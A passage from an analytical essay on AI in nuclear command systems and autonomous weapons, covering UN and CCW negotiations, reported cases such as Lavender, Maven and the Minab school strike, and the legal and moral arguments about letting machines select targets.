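Russia had a different reason, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research school in Singapore. It thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. Those states know their own systems best and might speak more openly in a small group. But a mistaken launch would harm other countries too, and the resolution did not prevent the nuclear-armed states from talking to each other.

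China abstained for reasons RSIS describes as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan also abstained, complaining that the resolution ignored risks outside nuclear command systems. This is a good objection, since AI used in ordinary intelligence work can also influence a leader. Pakistan further complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how states manage their nuclear command systems and how much they disclose. RSIS suspects the opponents also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behavior, which even a non-binding resolution can do.

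### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The treaty might seem a better place for an agreement because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to it.

Success there would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan told the UN committee in 2025 that it considers the treaty discriminatory and does not regard itself as bound by the review conferences.

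The parties to a different treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, did take up the issue. It bans nuclear weapons outright, and 75 countries have ratified it. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that speakers at a forum before the treaty's first review conference warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

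On December 4, 2026, the parties to the treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that their declaration warned about AI in early warning, command, control and communications. Almost 150 countries took part, including some that had only signed the treaty and some that came as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The declaration adds to the political pressure on them but does not commit them to anything.

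### What a government could do without breaking its promise

A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons still allows extensive use of AI in the steps before that decision. Software could classify the warning, estimate what the enemy intends, remove some of the options and draft a recommendation before the president hears anything.

The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) by Daryl Kimball, the organization's director. The commander was referring to the analysis of large amounts of data, which might be ordinary work, so the remark does not contradict Scharre and Depp's view that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority for the Pentagon. Kimball worries that faster operations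 could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the decision to use them.

Officers prepare plans long before a crisis, and in a crisis a president might have only a few minutes to decide. If an AI system had helped choose a plan's targets, nobody would have time to reconsider each one. Human control would depend on the officers who approved the plan beforehand, and a promise about the president's decision does not cover how carefully they must check the plan.

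The definition of AI leaves another gap. RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets and excludes those that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a program that launched missiles whenever two sensors reported an attack would not be AI. The Assembly's main demand applies to every nuclear command system, so it would still cover this program. But the policies the Assembly wants governments to publish concern only systems with AI.

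### Why nobody can check

Nuclear arms treaties have usually limited things that the other side can count. New START, which capped the American and Russian arsenals until it expired in early 2026, relied on satellites, data exchanges and inspections. Limits on software would be harder to check than limits on missile silos, which are large and fixed, because software can be copied in seconds and a computer can run a different program the day after an inspector leaves.

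Reading the code would not be enough either, because the behavior of a system that has learned from data depends on millions or billions of numbers. Inspectors would have to test it on many simulated attacks. They would then learn which attacks it misses and which harmless events it mistakes for missiles, and no government would willingly give an enemy that information. The Observer Research Foundation reports a related worry among non-nuclear states, which argue that countries become more suspicious of each other because it is hard to verify how much their nuclear systems rely on AI.

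The human's role is just as hard to inspect. A nuclear system with both semi-automatic and automatic modes, as Patriot has, could pass an inspection in one mode and operate in the other during a crisis. An inspector would also learn little about whether the officers on duty felt able to disagree with the software.

The promises still have some value. A government that wanted to use automation as a threat, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, would have to tell its opponent about the system. It would then be breaking its promise in public, so other countries could find out without inspectors. A government that fears a strike on its leadership might instead automate in secret, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter, and the promises would do much less to prevent that.

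### Proposals and objections

The simplest improvement would be better wording. The United States has already promised human control over actions that inform the decision, so it could ask China to accept the same language. Russia, India and Pakistan could publish statements at least as specific. China might refuse because it wants AI in early warning, but the broader wording allows that as long as people control the critical steps. A stronger objection is that governments would probably reach agreement by keeping the wording vague.

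Governments could make their promises more precise by describing procedures instead of software. They could say, for example, how many people must assess a warning, whether those people see data that has not passed through the AI system, and whether anyone can switch on a mode that launches without further approval. The United States already says publicly that it checks warnings with two kinds of sensor. A country can describe such rules without revealing code, and they come closer to describing the conditions under which a human really decides.

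Disclosure could still help an attacker by revealing which sensors to deceive or which officers to cut off. This concern is greater for a country with few weapons, because those weapons may depend on secrecy to survive. It supports Pakistan's point that states differ in what they can safely reveal. But a government could leave out locations, sensor settings and names, and it could share more with a rival in private than it publishes. Private sharing would also suit Russia, which prefers to discuss the subject among nuclear-armed states first.

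Governments can also review their own systems without waiting for an agreement. For example, the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends could test whether the president's advisers know which parts of a briefing came from AI. Foreign governments would still have to trust the results. But no country wants its own software error to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to review its systems honestly even if its rivals never see the results.

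## Should machines choose targets in conventional war?

As far as outsiders know, no country lets software launch nuclear weapons by itself, but in conventional war software already does much of the target selection. People debating "killer robots" often group together guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their operators, and programs that recommend targets to people. These systems raise different problems, and many of them are not autonomous weapons.

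### Guns that fire at missiles

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one in the Red Sea against a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. US officials said the missile came within about a mile of the ship. At typical cruise-missile speed, it was roughly six seconds from impact.

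Few people want to ban automated missile defenses. The target is a machine, there are usually few civilians nearby, and the crew switches on the automatic mode when it expects an attack. The main danger is that the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003.

Air defense is also becoming more autonomous as drones get cheaper. Small Wars Journal describes a developer who is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

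### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. "Last mile" AI is one way around this. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails. Until recently, this was the only way either side used machine vision at scale, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Because a person picks the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons.

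Russia seems to have let a drone choose its exact target in an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that a small Molniya drone flew toward a gas station, crashed into a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two other people. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had programmed it to fly to the station and pick its exact target there by itself, probably propane tanks.

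Some of the evidence is solid. Reporters photographed minicomputers inside two recovered Molniya drones, and the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that they were its product. Investigators say the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and that none of the roughly six drones that attacked that day was transmitting radio signals. They also say they identified from the code which objects the drones had learned to attack. The investigators' claims come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and the published photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people.

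Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, acknowledged similar tests by its forces in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently, though Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) had already described Ukrainian drones that coordinated in a swarm and chose when to strike.

Even in Zaporizhzhia, people made the most important choice when they sent the drone to a gas station. The software was only supposed to decide what to hit there. It is unclear whether the software's choice killed anyone, because the drone hit a wall on the way.

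### Software that recommends people to kill

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The Guardian put the number of people marked at 37,000, according to UPI (2024). Abraham's sources, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. According to Ynetnews, sources also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after finding it 90% accurate in a random sample.

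If these figures are right, they are alarming. An error rate of 10% would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that the target was a man would not have protected a male civilian whom the system had marked by mistake.

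The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is a militant, and said analysts must independently verify every target.

The army does not seem to deny using AI to suggest targets in general. Its website, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), described AI that "produces a recommendation" for an analyst, though this probably referred to the Gospel, a different system that suggests buildings. Both sides agree that software helped the army assemble information on suspects, but they disagree about what results it gave and how carefully people checked them. A rule that analysts must verify targets doesn't show that they did. But Abraham's sources are anonymous, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot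 fully test the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

### Can a machine tell who is a civilian?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot do this reliably. Software may recognize a rifle, but the man holding it could be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or a soldier trying to surrender, whom it would be illegal to shoot. A propane tank looks much the same at a gas station as at an army depot.

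A case from Syria shows that recognizing an object is only part of choosing a target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US forces used Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies AI to drone video and other surveillance. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

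If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. An autonomous weapon would have to make both judgments.

Defenders of autonomy reply that a weapon needs to distinguish only among the things it will meet. A drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert has a much easier job than one that hunts gunmen in a city. This is a good reply, but it justifies autonomous weapons only in such places, and an army that owns thousands of them may be tempted to use them elsewhere. Defenders can also point out that people misidentify targets too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

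### A proportionality judgment, worked through

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The phrase comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

As an invented example, suppose a rocket launcher stands next to an apartment building with ten people inside. If nobody destroys it, it will kill about four soldiers. The commander can use a large bomb or a small one:

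| | Large bomb | Small bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the launcher | 95% | 80% |
| Soldiers saved, on average | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Each resident's chance of dying | 30% | 5% |
| Civilian deaths, on average | 3 | 0.5 |

Software could calculate all of this, perhaps better than a tired officer, if it had good estimates of the bombs' effects and the number of people at home. It could show that the large bomb would save 0.6 more soldiers and kill 2.5 more civilians. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, so the commander should probably use the small bomb.

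If only the large bomb is available, are three civilian deaths excessive for an attack that saves about four soldiers? More data won't answer this, because it depends on how much weight civilian lives should have against a military gain, and reasonable commanders disagree. The gain may not even be lives saved, since destroying the launcher might open a supply road. Relying on averages also involves a moral choice, because some people would consider a 10% chance of killing all ten residents much worse than the certainty of killing one, even though the expected toll is the same.

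A programmer could give the software a fixed rule, such as one civilian death for each soldier saved. The machine would apply the rule consistently, but a person would have made the value judgment in advance, without knowing who was in the building or why the launcher mattered. Abraham's sources alleged that the Israeli army set a similar rule early in the Gaza war, allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says it does not make these assessments "categorically", and that commanders judge each strike on the information they have beforehand.

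Supporters of autonomy may answer that a commander can make the value judgment just before launching the drone. That works when the drone reaches a known site within minutes, but less well when it searches an area for hours, because a bus full of children might arrive after the commander has decided.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that would otherwise be a war crime, and nobody would be to blame. The programmer may have been unable to foresee what it would do, the commander did not choose the victim, and punishing a machine is pointless. People now call this the accountability gap. Machine learning widens the gap because it makes a weapon's mistakes harder to foresee.

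Even when a person approves a strike, it can be hard to identify who is accountable for it. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to news reports summarized by Just Security, a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated target information.

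US records still classified the school as a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that nobody saw the note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

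Accounts of AI's role differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's findings, lists excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and late satellite images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the opposite view from its sources. These accounts may be compatible, since people failed to correct the record, and software that condenses hours or days of planning into minutes left fewer chances for someone to notice.

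The US government said in March that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment on whether AI was involved. As of October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. This could help, because a program that compared new satellite images with old ones might have spotted the school.

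Critics could say that autonomous weapons would make it even harder to hold anyone responsible, because no person would make the final decision to fire. Defenders can reply that honest mistakes are not normally war crimes, so individuals often escape punishment for killing civilians whether or not they used AI, while the state remains responsible. They can add that somebody still decides to release an autonomous weapon, and a country could punish officers who do so recklessly. A weapon can also record what its sensors detected and why it fired, which might give investigators better evidence than a soldier's memory.

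These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. If a drone had passed its tests, the officer responsible for it could plausibly say that its mistake was unforeseeable. Good records help only if someone outside the chain of command can see them, and the Minab inquiry remains secret.

### Killing by algorithm

Another objection applies even when the machine picks the right target. Critics say it is wrong to kill a person when no human has considered whether he should die, because this treats him as an object to sort and process. Kramer writes of decisions that "reduce targets to data points". *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, August 2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

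The obvious reply to the objection about dignity is that war already kills people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew fires at coordinates on a map and may never learn who was there. It is hard to see why killing people with an autonomous drone would violate their dignity more than shelling them does. A critic might answer that the crew understands it is killing people and could refuse. That difference is real, but it may matter little to the people being shelled.

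The argument from dignity also applies to some strikes that a human approves. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has hardly considered that person as a human being. But the argument does not support banning every weapon that fires by itself, because nobody's dignity suffers when Phalanx shoots at a missile.

### Accidental escalation and cheap swarms

Fast autonomous weapons might start or widen a war by accident. For example, two rival navies could have patrol drones with orders to return fire. If a fault made one drone shoot, the other side's drones would respond within seconds, and a dozen vessels could be on fire before any officer understood what had happened. Trading programs reacted to one another in much the same way in the 2010 stock market crash. No known war has started like this, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

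Supporters can reply that losing a machine is less provocative than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike minutes before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The example also partly supports the critics, because an automatic retaliation system would not have called off the strike.

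Critics also fear that autonomous weapons will spread. The minicomputers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it sells them to "students, developers and startups". It does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible.

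A ban might prevent the largest attacks even if it failed to prevent small ones. One objection is that a ban would be pointless because no government can keep ordinary parts such as computers out of the wrong hands. But a swarm of thousands of armed drones also requires explosives, factories and trained people, which governments can control much more easily.

### Would machines be more humane?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas a robot could wait for clearer evidence of a threat, because losing a robot matters much less than losing a soldier. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines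 admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property when it was not necessary. He also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its rules.

Arkin's critics reply that a machine lacking anger would also lack mercy. Soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out a massacre, but a robot would do whatever its rules allowed. The people who set those rules may also want revenge. An Israeli intelligence officer, speaking of the demand for more targets, told reporters that the message was "we must dismantle Hamas, no matter the cost". Under that kind of pressure, angry people could use emotionless software to produce targets. Arkin's argument therefore works best for armies that sincerely want to obey the law, although they need the help least.

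A related argument is that more precise weapons save civilians. Some experts quoted by Kramer think armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit. A drone that could recognize children and turn away would be better than one that could not.

Early experience with AI in targeting gives this hope little support. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays a comparison by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, of the two years before and after Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the number of strikes does not explain the whole increase.

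The figures conflict with the simple explanation that better software made the campaign safer, but they don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had loosened the rules for part of Somalia, where strikes had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Even if AI made each strike safer, total civilian deaths could rise, because AI also makes strikes easier to carry out. If AI cut the average number of civilians killed per strike from 0.4 to 0.3, but an army then carried out 200 strikes instead of 100, the total would rise from 40 to 60. RUSI makes a similar point about Gaza, concluding that the Israeli army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

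### Jammed links and the cost of abstaining

The practical case for autonomy is that a pilot cannot control a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Pilots have also become prime targets, and an autonomous drone doesn't need one. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes how AI guidance could make jamming less effective, and considers whether decoys might fool that guidance.

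However, last-mile guidance already solves much of this problem without letting the machine choose. The operator picks the target while the link works, and the drone needs autonomy only for the final approach. Some drones also trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The argument for letting a drone choose its own target is strongest when it must fly a long way through jamming to find a moving target, such as a missile launcher. The argument hardly applies to a fixed target such as a gas station.

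Supporters also say that a country that gives up autonomous weapons may lose to one that doesn't. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, presents this as a conflict between survival and ethics. It is difficult to tell a country under invasion that it must fight with worse weapons than the invader. But this is only an argument against one country giving them up alone. If all sides gain the same advantage, they may end up with more dangerous weapons and be no safer, which is a reason to seek limits that bind everyone. Such limits would be hard to verify, as with nuclear software, because an update might be enough to let a last-mile drone pick its own targets.

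### What better machines would change

Suppose soldiers wrongly identify 5% of targets and today's autonomous drones wrongly identify 10%. A critic can reasonably demand a ban because the drones would kill more innocent people. If engineers later cut the drones' error rate to 2%, the same reasoning favors the drones, and a government that insisted on using soldiers would have to justify the extra deaths. Someone who supports a ban only because of present failures should therefore be ready to drop it, or ask for a temporary ban that depends on test results.

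Those tests would have to be demanding. An average error rate is a poor guide to how a drone will perform against an enemy who paints decoys and parks launchers beside schools. A software fault could also make a thousand drones repeat the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers would probably make different ones.

The argument from dignity holds that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, even if the machine is never mistaken. More accurate machines would not weaken this argument, but anyone who accepts it must be willing to keep the ban even if human soldiers would kill more civilians. At the error rates above, if each mistake killed one person, the ban would lead to 30 additional wrongful deaths for every 1,000 targets.

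Technical progress could make the remaining dangers worse. Armies and armed groups are more likely to want drones that reliably find their targets, and faster drones leave officers less time to stop an exchange of fire that began by accident.

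## Where do states stand on rules for autonomous weapons?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any weapon. Since 2013, governments have discussed new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a large majority now say they want to start negotiating. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to write "an instrument" over the next two years but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

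### How one country can stop the rest

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which countries add agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons. *Disarmament and non-proliferation*, from the Swiss Mission in Geneva, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The most recent protocol is from 2003.

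The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Any party can therefore stop the others from starting negotiations on an autonomous weapons protocol, even though each protocol binds only the countries that accept it.

Many international bodies vote when they cannot agree, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) does not, even on questions of procedure, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. A single objection can therefore block a proposal. If each of the 128 parties had a hypothetical 1% chance of objecting, independent of the others, the chance that all would let a proposal through would be only about 28%. Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war, favors a treaty.

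One advantage of consensus is that the countries with the weapons are more likely to accept the result. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all joined the CCW's 1996 protocol restricting landmines. None of them joined the complete ban on anti-personnel mines that other countries negotiated outside the CCW a year later.

### The experts' draft

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can take part in the group, so most of its experts are diplomats.

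The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that in 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for something more specific, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant the group would draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

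Progress was slow. After one session, Varella wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024) that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome. But its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text, and by the end of 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on much of it.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a slightly broader definition in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), covering weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's definition doesn't mention identifying targets. If a person identified a group of vehicles and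 a drone then chose which one to hit, the drone might therefore be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition but not under the *Rolling text*.

The draft had two tiers. It would ban systems that cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. It would restrict the rest by requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could mean limiting the kinds of targets a weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may operate.

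The ban would change little by itself, because using an inherently indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. The restrictions would add more, because existing law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions but does not specify how long a drone may search before the commander's judgment about civilians is out of date.

The ICRC wants the ban to go further. In a working paper for the group's final session (ICRC, 2026), it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the others to attack only "military objectives by nature". A tank or a military radar qualifies, but a house does not, because it becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it. Under this rule, Phalanx could still shoot at missiles, but Russia could not lawfully send an autonomous drone to pick out propane tanks at a gas station.

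The expert group finished on September 4, 2026, and adopted its report by consensus. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a breakthrough. But Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian diplomats had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. Someone familiar with the talks described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report "significantly watered down", but noted that it left stronger action possible in November.

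### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do next. These conferences take place every five years. Before this one opened in Geneva, governments had two proposals for negotiating a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

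The conference nearly failed over observers' right to speak. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had used its time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and that any party be able to stop them. Ireland called this "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda. On Monday, November 16, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda as well, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

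Once the delegates got to the subject, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen countries supported finishing within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports how the wording then changed:

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
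| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 a.m., the supporters of a treaty had given up the promise of a binding result, but Russia still refused to agree. It reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final version contained neither. The head of its delegation had reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

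The final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the group will draft the instrument and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will choose between the two after the drafting is finished.

### A step forward or a failure?

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Switzerland had supported launching negotiations in 2025, so it was defending a compromise weaker than its own position.

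The wording gives the Swiss some support. The group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and it now has to produce the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" has also led to a binding treaty before. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. Thöni told AFP that the new talks should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it allows but can regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The two tiers could therefore survive even though the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is gone.

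But the cybercrime committee had a mandate for a convention and could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The CCW group has neither. Russia or the United States could object to the draft, to making it binding, or to adopting it at all. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, called it an "empty agreement".

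I think the critics are closer to the truth. The change from "elements" to "an instrument" is real, but the main obstacle was always that a few governments do not want binding rules, not that there was no draft text, and those governments kept their veto. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for new rules by 2026, and they repeated the call in August, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Even if everything goes well, a protocol would now come at least two years late, and countries would then have to ratify it.

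### How many countries want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things:

| Number of states | What the number measures |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted in a UN committee in October 2026 for negotiations on "an instrument" |
| 130 | Have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | Supported, or were open to, negotiating a binding instrument midway through the Review Conference |
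| 76 | Had by September 2026 supported negotiations based on the expert group's draft |

The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiations, which is weaker than the title suggests. The counts of 130 and 76 come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which is the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. All three counts therefore come from campaigners, though the team publishes a list of the states.

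Of the 76 states, 70 are CCW parties, a majority of the 128. But they endorsed drafts from before the final session, not the weakened text that the group adopted. Some have also never said that the result should be binding.

The countries that speak most in the talks are more divided. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 most active in the March 2026 session. Half supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

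On October 29, 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The resolution is not binding, and "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines, which probably explains why so many governments could vote for it.

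Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States has since joined them in opposition.

### The countries that want binding rules

Supporters of a treaty include most of Latin America and Africa, several European countries, and Pakistan. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decision-makers and that a general duty to take precautions is too vague when a machine chooses the target. Many also fear being attacked with autonomous weapons. A ban may greatly benefit countries that cannot afford swarms of autonomous drones, since they would give up little by accepting it.

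The New Indian Express reports that the countries with autonomous weapons technology are reluctant to accept restrictions. That helps explain why states' positions differ, though it does not make these countries' argument wrong.

### The United States and Russia

The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. American officials have argued for years that existing law is adequate and that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more precise. The precision argument is much stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against the draft's restrictions, which would still allow a precise weapon under supervision.

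In the United States, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including certain human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

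These are real safeguards, but the United States can change them on its own. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive, one day before the expert group finished its report in Geneva. A treaty would be harder to change, which would help protect good rules but could also keep rules in place after technology had made them obsolete.

Russia also says that existing law covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defense interests. The United States and Russia want similar outcomes, but in November the United States helped weaken the text, while Russia refused even to use the word "negotiate". Russia is fighting a war in which both sides are testing weapons that a treaty might restrict.

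### China, India and Israel

China says it wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire mission.
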